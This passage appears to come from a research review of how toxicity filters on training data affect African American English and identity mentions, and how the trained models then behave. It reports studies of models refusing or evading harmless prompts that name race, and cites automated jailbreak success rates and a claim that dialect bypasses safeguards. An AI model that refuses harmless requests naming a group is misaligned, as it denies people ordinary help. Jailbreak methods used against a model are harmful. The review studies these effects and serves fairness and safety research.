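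Every sentence in the set had already triggered some filter. The comparison therefore shows which systems react to flagged text about transgender people, but not how much of all the text about them in the web pages each system would delete. If only one transgender mention in a thousand got into the set, a system that removed 76.8% of the mentions there would delete fewer than one in a thousand overall.

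In the same study, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences a filter had flagged. The team chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure is probably lower for a typical batch of deletions. One of the sentences was a film critic's friendly description of a lesbian character and a drag queen.

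### Chat and instruction data

All of these removal rates come from web text for pretraining. Fine-tuning data is different, and it varies a great deal. Zhao and colleagues collected a million conversations by offering the public free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish them, then compared the result with five other datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. These are the shares of turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged:

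| Dataset | Source of the prompts | User turns flagged | Chatbot turns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Language model | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Dolly | Expert writers | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| ShareGPT | Users | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| WildChat | Users | 6.05% | 5.18% |

Filtering a dataset like Alpaca would remove almost none of any community's text. The tool would delete about 15 of its 52,002 pairs. Even if all 15 belonged to a group with 500 examples, the group would lose only 3% of its examples. A toxicity classifier might flag a few more pairs, but prompts written by a language model contain little toxic language and probably little AAE.

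Filters would remove more text from real chat logs. On WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns, though at a threshold of only 0.1. Detoxify and OpenAI's tool both flagged 3.73% of turns, and at least one of them flagged 10.46%, so a developer who deletes whatever either tool flags would lose nearly three times as much as one who requires both. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one tool had flagged and found most of the flags correct. They also report that 88.5% of the user turns flagged by OpenAI's tool were flagged as sexual. If filters mostly delete sexual text from chat logs, the harmless text at greatest risk may be questions about health, relationships and sexual orientation, as it was with the C4 word list.

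Developers do delete conversations on this scale. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the makers of WildChat-4.8M, a larger collection, removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the total, and kept 3.20 million. Toxicity is much rarer in other chat logs. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9% of user turns in conversations from five chatbot platforms.

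Nobody seems to have published removal rates for chat or instruction data broken down by dialect or by the identity groups the text mentions, so any estimate for fine-tuning has to rely on the studies of web text.

The share formula and the arithmetic of concentration apply to any dataset. The direction of the errors is probably the same too, because developers use the same classifiers on both kinds of data and the classifiers score only the text. The size of the errors is much less certain. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran a classifier trained on modern web text over digitised historical books and newspapers. It gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and too much weight to words such as "army" and "fear". A classifier might make equally odd errors on a fine-tuning set of medical notes or game dialogue.

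*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) concludes that automated toxicity scores are not sufficient to decide which messages are unsuitable for a chat dataset. Volunteers and moderators chose which messages to delete, and the deleted messages did have much higher Detoxify scores on average than the ones they kept.

The choice between a fixed threshold and a fixed quota matters more for fine-tuning data than for web text. *Apertus* (2025) describes a pretraining corpus from which the developers deleted the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. No language loses a larger share of its documents than another, but a dialect within a language still can. Applied to Alpaca, the same rule would delete 2,600 pairs. Nearly all of them would be harmless, because Alpaca contains almost no real abuse, and they would include AAE and identity mentions that the classifier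 mistakes for abuse.

Fine-tuning sets are also small. After losing more than a third of its AAE documents, C4 still had 280,604 of them. A company's help-desk data might contain 20 AAE conversations. A filter with a true removal rate of 20% would delete four of them on average, but seven or more about one time in twelve. With so few examples, the developer couldn't tell whether a high count was due to bias in the filter or to chance.

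A larger public collection such as WildChat would be a better place to measure the rates. The main obstacle is finding the AAE in it, because the usual dialect labels are unreliable.

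## How filtering changes the model's treatment of communities

Deleting text affects a community only if it changes how the trained model behaves. The model might be worse at understanding users who write in African American English (AAE). It might write less well about a group, or refuse harmless requests that name the group, such as a question about Muslim wedding customs. It might also fail to recognise abuse aimed at the group. These outcomes can occur separately. For example, a model trained on few slurs may write politely about gay people but miss an insult directed at them.

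Most of the relevant experiments removed text from pretraining data, from which a model learns nearly everything it knows about a dialect. A model has already processed billions of words before fine-tuning begins, so removing the same text at that stage should do less harm, although fine-tuning can also make a model forget things.

### Perplexity on dialect and identity mentions

Researchers often measure how well a model handles a kind of text by its perplexity, which shows how much the text surprises the model:

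perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)],

where n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The expression in square brackets is the loss per token, so adding 0.7 to the loss roughly doubles the perplexity. High perplexity is only an indirect sign of poor understanding, because a model can find a sentence unusual and still answer it sensibly.

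*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) used this measure to test four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) fine-tunes the model on non-toxic comments to try to make it unlearn abusive language. The other three methods are applied while the model generates text. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal representations, GeDi combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model, and output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one a classifier scores as least toxic.

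The team computed perplexity on tweets in AAE and on crowdworkers' rewrites of those tweets in mainstream English. They also collected 1,000 tweets with identity mentions. In all three sets, they kept only tweets that Perspective scored as non-toxic.

Perplexity rose on the harmless mainstream tweets, but rose more on the AAE tweets and the identity mentions. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on identity mentions. Output filtering didn't change perplexity because it leaves the model's probabilities alone. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on mainstream English. At the strongest GeDi setting in this comparison, it was almost 400 times as high, although a model with perplexity that high on ordinary AAE would be useless in practice.

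Crowdworkers then compared how the detoxified models and the original GPT-2 continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity but also made the continuations worse. The decline was greater for AAE prompts, especially in staying on topic. This evidence is weaker than the perplexity results because 50 prompts is a small sample and, as Xu and colleagues point out, crowdworkers often misjudge AAE.

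Of the four methods, only DAPT retrains the main model on filtered text, so it comes closest to filtering fine-tuning data. It also seems to have damaged the writing least, since the crowdworkers rated the other three methods as less fluent than the original model. But Xu and colleagues selected its training data by human ratings instead of classifier scores, using comments from Civil Comments that fewer than 10% of raters had called toxic.

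The DAPT test also lacks a control model fine-tuned on unfiltered comments. Xu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a GPT-2 that had no fine-tuning. Online comments differ from tweets in length, topic and style, so part of the rise in perplexity on AAE tweets may come from training on comments of any kind. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their results in general. We therefore can't tell from their experiment how much of the damage came from the filtering.

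### Pretraining on text filtered by Perspective

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of filtering by toxicity score in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, which its makers had already cleaned with the word list, and three more on versions of C4 that excluded documents with high Perspective scores.

To measure toxicity, they had each model continue thousands of prompts 25 times each and counted how often at least one of a prompt's continuations scored above 0.5. The last two columns below show changes in perplexity, calculated from their published losses.

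| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic at least once, non-toxic prompts | Toxic at least once, toxic prompts | Perplexity, text scoring below 0.1 | Perplexity, text scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | +3% | +72% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | +2% | +93% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | +19% | +146% |

The filters clearly made the models less toxic. They also made them much worse at predicting text that Perspective considers toxic, which is partly the purpose. But a classifier that mistakes harmless AAE for abuse puts some of that AAE in the last column, where the models' predictions worsened most.

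All three thresholds are far stricter than the usual 0.5 or 0.7. Only 0.6% of the documents in C4 score 0.5 or more, so even the mildest of these filters deleted about 25 times as many documents as a threshold of 0.5 would have. The model trained with the strictest filter had about the same overall loss as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

Welbl and colleagues then compared groups. They used Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people of different ethnic backgrounds, along with tweets in AAE and in mainstream English. For each group they calculated

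loss gap = loss of the filtered model − loss of the unfiltered model,

so that differences already present in the unfiltered model would cancel out. Filtering raised the loss for every group, but more for actresses than for actors, more for marginalised ethnic groups than for European Americans, and more for AAE tweets than for mainstream ones.

Some of these differences appeared only after filtering. The unfiltered model had nearly the same loss on sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412), so filtering created that gap. The unfiltered model also had a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on those about European Americans (3.68), but filtering raised the loss most for Hispanic Americans. The loss on AAE tweets was already higher than on mainstream ones before filtering (5.53 versus 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

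The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause. Welbl and colleagues did not train a model on a random 22% of C4, and losing that much data might by itself hurt performance more on text that was already rare. This objection is weaker for the comparison between actresses and actors, because the unfiltered model handled text about both equally well.

Annotators who read the models' output noticed little of this. They rated whether continuations were grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt, and the filtered models differed from the original by at most four percentage points on any of the three. These ratings are averages over general web prompts, so they don't rule out worse writing about particular groups.

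The annotators also judged toxicity. Under the strictest filter, the share of continuations they considered toxic fell from 11% to 2% when the prompts were AAE tweets, and from 10% to 4% when they were mainstream tweets. These figures come from only 100 continuations each and have standard errors of two to four points, so they are too imprecise to show that the filter helped one dialect more than the other. But AAE speakers may have benefited, since the filtered model seems less likely to respond to them with abuse.

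Perspective's results were less favourable, with the filtered model still rated toxic more often after AAE prompts (22%) than after mainstream ones (14%). Many of Perspective's high scores were false positives. Among the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who checked the model with the same classifier might conclude that it needed still more filtering.

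### How a small loss gap can hide a large effect

A loss gap close to zero doesn't prove that a model treats a group well. Welbl and colleagues demonstrate this for filters that reject some of a model's output. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the filtered model still produces any given text at least ε times as often as before. The text's total log-probability therefore falls by at most −ln ε, and spread over n tokens this raises the loss per token by no more than

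−(ln ε) / n.

If a badly biased filter accepted only 1% of the model's sentences about actresses but all of its other sentences, the model would almost stop writing about actresses. Yet its loss per token on a 100-token text would rise by at most 4.6 / 100 = 0.046, a perplexity increase of less than 5%.

The proof covers filters on output, but Welbl and colleagues warn that similar concerns apply to filtered training data. A large loss gap is therefore good evidence of unequal treatment, but a small gap is only weak evidence of equal treatment, so testers also need to look at what the model writes.

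### What AAE speakers want from a chatbot

If filtering makes a model worse at AAE, the harm depends partly on whether people want the model to use the dialect. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three language models translate the chatbot's side of 100 conversations into AAE, with light, medium or heavy use of dialect. Twelve university students who grew up with AAE and often use it rated the results. They preferred the mainstream English version on every quality measured, by the largest margins on trustworthiness and fit with the chatbot's role.

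When the chatbot spoke aloud, the best version combined an African American voice with mainstream wording. Eight students rated these spoken conversations.

The students may have disliked poor imitation more than AAE itself. The models relied heavily on altered spellings, and some students said that a chatbot meant to sound like a middle-aged woman sounded like a young man. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) gave their models real examples of AAE to follow, and Black American annotators found the output about as authentic as transcribed interviews.

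Sandoval and colleagues also surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations. In formal ones, such as writing an email, participants tended to want mainstream English. In casual ones, they were more open to African American English, and many wanted to be able to switch between the two.

Both studies concern what a chatbot writes, but AAE speakers who prefer replies in mainstream English still need the model to understand AAE. For example, "She be working late" means in AAE that she regularly works late, so a scheduling assistant that takes the sentence to be only about tonight has misread it. If filtering harms comprehension of AAE, it affects these users whatever style of reply they prefer.

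### Recognising abuse

A model used for moderation or customer service has to recognise abuse, and it probably learns to do so partly from toxic text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this on models with 1.5 billion weights. They pretrained each one on a differently filtered version of C4 or of the Pile, a collection that includes books, code and research papers. They then fine-tuned every model to recognise toxic text and tested it on three public collections of hateful or offensive language. These are the results for C4, as changes relative to the model trained on all the data:

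| Perspective filter | Data kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the least toxic text | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| No filter | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Models trained on more strictly filtered data produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. The model that recognised toxic text best was trained with an inverse filter, which deletes the text with the lowest toxicity scores. The results for the Pile followed the same pattern. Welbl and colleagues also found a modest decline in recognition, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed abuse and false alarms) of 0.73 for a toxicity classifier built on their strictly filtered model, compared with 0.78 for one built on the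 unfiltered model.

The loss is small at ordinary thresholds. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for the model trained on unfiltered C4, and these differ by almost two points on one of the test collections, so a decline of 1.6% could be partly noise. The decline at a threshold of 0.3 is harder to attribute to noise. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on the latest round of DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples, but barely changed on ToxiGen, from 91.1% to 90.2%.

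The thresholds Longpre and colleagues used don't correspond to those of Welbl and colleagues. Longpre and colleagues started from C4 without the word-list filter, and a threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of it. The share removed is therefore a better guide to how strict a filter was than the threshold.

These scores are averages over all the groups that the abuse targets. A filter that deletes most discussions of anti-gay slurs but few of racist ones might mainly weaken recognition of anti-gay abuse, and this wouldn't be visible in the averages. Every model was also fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples, from which it could relearn what the filter had removed, so a model without such training might lose more.

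### Steering models that have seen toxic text

Toxic training data may even make a model easier to control afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training each mixture twice with different random seeds.

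They then steered the models away from toxicity by finding a direction in each model's internal representations that separates toxic from harmless text, and shifting the representations toward the harmless side while the model wrote. The table gives the average Perspective score of the output on ToxiGen prompts, from 0 to 100. The loss on ordinary web text, in brackets, measures how much the steering damages the model in general.

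| Steering | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but with steering it was much less toxic. Strong steering hurt the 4chan model more, so it is fairer to compare settings that do similar general damage than settings of equal strength. Medium steering of the 4chan model (loss 2.85) gave a toxicity of 8.2, while strong steering of the clean model (loss 2.88) gave 19.8. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

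Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its representations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. For a concept with direction v_i, they define its entanglement as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

the largest overlap with any other concept, where all directions have length 1. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare kind of sequence was highly entangled with the others, and became less so as the team added more examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may likewise overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity then disturbs them too. With more toxic text the direction becomes more distinct, and steering can target it more precisely.

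Results from the larger models partly support this account. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal representations separated toxic from harmless text slightly better in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on C4 alone. The average gain was about one percentage point, but it was larger in the parts of the model that were already best at separating the two, which are the parts steering acts on.

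The benefit depended on the method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, brought toxicity down to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one with 10% 4chan data. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful examples brought the scores to 39.3 and 37.6, a much smaller difference.

The team also measured attack success on 200 harmful requests with GCG, one of the automated attacks that Pandey and colleagues used. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two models were equally safe. The results provide little evidence that toxic pretraining strengthens safeguards and none that it weakens them.

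These experiments do not show that developers should add abusive text to fine-tuning data. The toxic text was in the pretraining data, and later training corrected for it. Toxic text in fine-tuning data comes after the safety training, and there may be no later training to undo its effects. Filtering fine-tuning data also probably leaves the model's concept of toxicity largely intact, because the model learned it much earlier.

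### Refusals of harmless requests

Xu, Welbl and Longpre studied models without refusal training, so their experiments can't show whether filtering makes a model refuse harmless requests that name a group. Filtering could make refusals more or less common. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 100 requests that mention Muslims, with 80 harmless ones that are answered and 20 hostile ones that are refused. A filter that deletes 20% of the harmless requests and 70% of the hostile ones leaves 64 answers and 6 refusals, so the share of refusals falls from 20% to 9%. The model might then refuse too little. If the hostile requests are politely worded and the filter instead deletes only 5% of them, 19 refusals remain and the share rises to 23%.

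Recent studies find that naming a group can change how a model responds. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests with neutral sentence templates in English and Swahili. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Terms for race or ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals, and the refusal rate for "Black person" was 17.8%. The prompts had the same meaning in both languages, which suggests that certain English words triggered the refusals. Google's Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language, which shows that a widely used model can avoid the problem.

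Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared naming an identity with writing in a dialect. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to complete about 2,200 sentences taken from Wikipedia. In some versions the user began with a line such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others there was no such introduction, and the instruction was in mainstream English, AAE or Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore). Qwen never refused. These are the numbers of sentences that Gemma failed to complete without openly refusing, usually because it asked for more information:

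| How the user wrote | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| Introduced himself as Black | 630 |
| Introduced himself as White or Singaporean (both together) | 848 |
| AAE, no introduction | 116 |
| Mainstream English, no introduction | 95 |
| Singlish, no introduction | 16 |

A user who said he was Black got the most evasive replies. Haq and Saldías estimate that saying he was Black rather than White raised the probability of a failed response by 7.5 percentage points, after adjusting for the difficulty of each sentence. Those prompts differed by only one word, so this is fairly strong evidence of unequal treatment.

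They also conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that bypasses the model's safeguards, but their figures don't support that for AAE. Mainstream English without an introduction led to fewer evasive replies than AAE did, so leaving out the introduction explains most of the drop. The sentences also weren't harmful requests. Gemma openly refused only 38 times in the experiment, most often (15 times) when the user said he was White.

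The quality of the answers hardly depended on the dialect. Haq and Saldías measured how close each completion was to the original Wikipedia sentence, and the scores differed by around 0.01 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. But only the instruction was in dialect ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"). The sentence to complete was always in mainstream English, so the models needed almost no knowledge of AAE.

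Models have done less well in tests with realistic dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fleisig and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 informal prompts by native speakers of ten varieties of English. The models often understood the less standard varieties poorly and gave worse replies. Both models are now several generations old.

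A model can also harm a group by refusing too little. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines malicious requests that differ only in the group they target, and reports that the type and length of refusals vary between groups. A model could therefore be overcautious about harmless questions that name one community and still help someone insult another.

### Prejudice with other sources

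Unequal treatment of AAE would exist even without toxicity filters. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which Kondapally and colleagues describe in detail. Hofmann's team adapted a sociolinguistic method in which listeners judge speakers' character from recordings in different dialects. They gave language models a tweet in AAE or its equivalent in mainstream English, followed by a prompt such as "A person who says this is", and compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives.

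The models associated African American English (AAE) with more negative traits, such as being lazy or dirty, even when the two tweets being compared meant the same thing. The dialect also affected their judgements about employment and crime. When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, the models' descriptions were comparatively positive. Neither increasing model size nor training on human feedback removed the hidden prejudice.

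Kondapally and colleagues found that it persists in newer models. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits, each from 1 to 5. All three rated the AAE versions as less articulate and less sophisticated on average. They measured the size of each difference as

d = mean difference within pairs / standard deviation of those differences,

where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When the models rated each tweet separately, most differences were small or medium, and for articulateness d was between 0.59 and 0.69. The differences usually grew when the models saw both tweets side by side, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants might therefore get more biased results than one who has it rate them individually.

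Neither study compares filtered with unfiltered training data, so neither shows that filtering caused the prejudice. The models may have learned it from how people write about AAE speakers. The feedback stage can add more prejudice. During this stage, reward models score a language model's replies. Haq and Saldías cite Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models often gave lower scores to text in AAE and were on average 4% less accurate on it.

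Filtering could make such prejudice worse by deleting ordinary AAE and leaving a larger share of stereotyped AAE, but it could also remove mockery of AAE speakers. Only a comparison with an unfiltered model can separate these effects from prejudice the model would have learned anyway. This is why the loss gaps Welbl and colleagues measured are valuable, even though their models are old.

None of these experiments fine-tunes the same model with and without a toxicity filter and measures both the attack success rate (ASR) and the treatment of groups. Hu and colleagues filtered fine-tuning data with moderation models and measured the ASR, but not how the resulting models treated dialects or identity mentions. Xu and colleagues measured how GPT-2 treated dialects and identity mentions after fine-tuning on non-toxic text, but GPT-2 had no safeguards to protect. Developers who filter fine-tuning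 data therefore have no direct measurement of how much safety the filter adds for a given loss to any community.

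## Correcting the score and the review of flagged text

A developer who wants to keep filtering by toxicity score can try to make the score fairer, or have someone check the flagged examples before deleting them. Most of these remedies come from content moderation. The studies behind them did not measure the attack success rate (ASR), so they can show whether a filter would delete less harmless text but not whether the safeguards would still work.

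### Debiasing and relabelling

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared ways of training a less biased classifier. They used 86,000 tweets that people had labelled as hateful, abusive or neither, and estimated each tweet's dialect with the model that Dodge and colleagues later applied to C4.

One method, debiased training, pairs the main model with a simple one whose only input is the estimated dialect. Training them together encourages the main model to rely on patterns that dialect can't explain, and the researchers then discard the simple model. Another method trains on only the third of the tweets whose correct labels a classifier was least confident in. This is meant to leave out easy examples, which a classifier can get right by shortcuts such as treating any swear word as abuse.

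Zhou and colleagues then tried correcting the labels. They reasoned that an African American English (AAE) tweet and its equivalent in mainstream English should have the same label. They showed GPT-3 four example translations and had it rewrite the AAE tweets in mainstream English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version of a "toxic" tweet harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or about 12%.

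| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

The last three columns come from a separate set of 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their own race. Only relabelling narrowed the racial gap in flagging much, by about a third. This was mainly because the classifier flagged fewer tweets by Black authors, rather than becoming more lenient with everyone. After relabelling, it still flagged about one in eight harmless AAE tweets.

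Three of the researchers checked 50 of the 954 corrected labels and agreed with 84% on average, which suggests that around 150 of the corrections were wrong. GPT-3 also often changed more than the dialect. In one published example it replaced the n-word with "guy", and in another it replaced a swear word with "like". A third tweet kept both its swear word and its toxic label. The method may therefore have worked partly by removing swear words. Zhou and colleagues warn against using it in practice, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and sometimes produces toxic text itself. They recommend human translations, and annotators who speak AAE.

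False positives from identity mentions were easier to reduce. Training on the hardest third of the data cut the false positive rate on tweets with neutral terms for minorities from 10.2% to 6.3%, with no loss of overall accuracy.

Later work on dialect has made modest progress. In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) trained a model on about 45,000 online posts to make five judgements, including whether a post was offensive, whether the offence was intentional and whether the author belonged to the group concerned. A model trained only to spot offensive posts flagged 37.2% of the harmless AAE posts and 19.0% of the other harmless posts. Training on all five judgements lowered these rates to 33.1% and 18.1%. Adding dialect detection slightly helped the single-task model but made the five-task model worse,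 raising its rate for AAE to 35.3%. Even the best version was almost twice as likely to flag harmless text if it was in AAE.

### A separate threshold for each group

Instead of retraining the classifier, a developer could give each group its own threshold. The aim is to choose a threshold t for each group g so that

P(score ≥ t_g | harmless text from group g) = α,

with the same false positive rate α for every group. If the classifier gives harmless AAE inflated scores, its threshold has to be higher.

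Suppose a dataset has 1,000 AAE texts and 9,000 others, and a tenth of each group is abusive. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags 80% of the abuse in both groups, but it also flags 15% of the harmless AAE and only 5% of the other harmless text. Raising the AAE threshold to 0.85 brings that 15% down to 5%, but the filter then catches only 60% of the abuse in AAE. (All these rates are invented.)

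| Rule | Harmless AAE deleted, of 900 | AAE abuse kept, of 100 | Other abuse kept, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for all text | 135 | 20 | 180 |
| 0.85 for AAE, dialect known | 45 | 40 | 180 |
| 0.85 for AAE, dialect inferred | 68 | 35 | 214 |

When the dialect is known, the higher threshold keeps 90 more harmless texts and 20 more abusive ones. But fine-tuning data rarely comes with dialect labels, so a second classifier has to infer them. The last row uses the error rates of the dialect classifier that Spliethöver and colleagues built, which recognised 74% of AAE tweets and mistook 19% of the others for AAE. It assumes that the higher threshold also lowers the catch rate for abuse not in AAE to 60%, and that the two classifiers' errors are unrelated. The filter then keeps fewer harmless AAE texts, and most of the extra abuse it lets in is not in AAE.

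The problem grows as AAE becomes rarer. Only 2% of the tweets in the full test set had the AAE label. At that share, with the same error rates, only about 7% of the tweets that the classifier marks as AAE would really be AAE.

Identity mentions don't have this difficulty, because a program can simply look for the word "gay". But a higher threshold for all texts containing "gay" would also apply to attacks on gay people. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, make the same objection about dialect: making a classifier less sensitive to a dialect also reduces the protection of its speakers. (Two of the three work for Tuteliq, a company in online safety.)

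Changing a threshold also can't help if the classifier gives friendly and hostile texts similar scores. Sabadin and colleagues cite the HateCheck test suite, which includes one case that uses "queer" to attack someone and another that uses it to celebrate queer rights. Four models tested in 2021 correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless cases with reclaimed slurs, although they classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open systems in eleven languages, and a system matched the accuracy of an individual native speaker in only four of the 55 combinations. These tests measured how well each system ranked hateful text above similar-looking harmless text, so a different threshold would not have changed the result.

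The extra abuse may have little effect on safeguards. A few dozen more insults might hardly change the ASR, though they could still teach the model to be rude.

### Letting users allow terms

In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) tested a different use of two thresholds, in which users decide what to do with text that scores between them. Their system used Perspective to score phrases in a chatbot's replies. It showed replies scoring below 0.35 and blocked those at 0.7 or above. For replies in between, it told the user which phrases had caused the score and asked whether to show the reply. A user who chose to see it could then allow those phrases for the rest of the session, keep them blocked or postpone the decision.

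Thirty volunteers from Google DeepMind, where most of the team worked, each had two conversations about identity with Chinchilla, one of the company's language models. One conversation used the new system and the other used a single threshold of 0.35, in random order. Three people failed an attention check, which left 27.

Given the choice, participants always looked at the blocked reply, and 68.3% of the time they allowed its phrases from then on. The filter activated 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 under the single threshold. Participants also rated the chatbot more usable, at 66.8 out of 100 against 58.9, but felt less able to modify its responses. Chien and colleagues suggest that the choice may have raised expectations of control that the system didn't meet. One participant reported talking mostly about class because questions about race and LGBT rights so often got the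 reply "I don't know".

The team recruited from internal groups interested in responsible AI and asked no demographic questions, so the study can't show whether the system helps people who use reclaimed slurs. The system also filtered a chatbot's output, not training data. For training data, a company could ask the people who wrote the messages which terms to allow, but often it can no longer reach them. If the company makes the list itself, allowing a term will also let through hostile uses of it. A slur that scores above 0.7 stays blocked regardless of anyone's preferences.

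### Review by community members

A developer can also have people review flagged examples instead of deleting them automatically. The linguistics students who read flagged sentences for Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues would have kept most of them, so review could keep much of the text that a filter would delete. The choice of reviewers matters because outsiders often misjudge a community's language.

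In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) measured how often members of a group and outsiders disagree about whether a post is toxic. They collected 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Review by community members can therefore keep harmless text in the data and catch abuse that outsiders miss.

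The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of labels and tested it against community members' judgements. Accuracy was 72.3% with outsiders' labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of both groups and 75.2% with community members' labels. The last two differ by only about two of the 669 test posts, and the model trained on community members' labels had an advantage because the test used the same group's judgements. These results support including community members but don't show that a developer has to exclude outsiders.

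Community members also disagree among themselves, especially on whether a slur is reclaimed. In the study by Chance and colleagues, annotators agreed somewhat more on whether a text was derogatory (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19 to 0.33, depending on the slur). The author's identity also seemed to matter less to their decisions about derogatory texts, although the sample was too small for a significant result. Reviewers would therefore probably do better to judge whether a text is an attack than whether it reclaims a slur.

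Agreement may be higher on other material. Suvarna and colleagues report alphas of 0.30 to 0.47 for their posts. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, reports moderate to high agreement on whether an example is harmful. Chance and colleagues used only posts that contained slurs, which may be close to the hardest case for agreement.

Chance and colleagues paid each annotator $45 to judge 100 texts, or 45 cents per text. A filter that flagged 6% of 10,000 chat examples, roughly the share of user turns that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat, would leave 600 to review. At that rate, having three people review each one would cost $810, compared with $13,500 for the whole dataset. The annotators answered up to seven questions per text, so a simple choice between keeping and deleting might cost less. These figures leave out the work of finding reviewers, which can be considerable. Chance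 and colleagues wanted 15 annotators per slur, but only 21 people in total finished the task.

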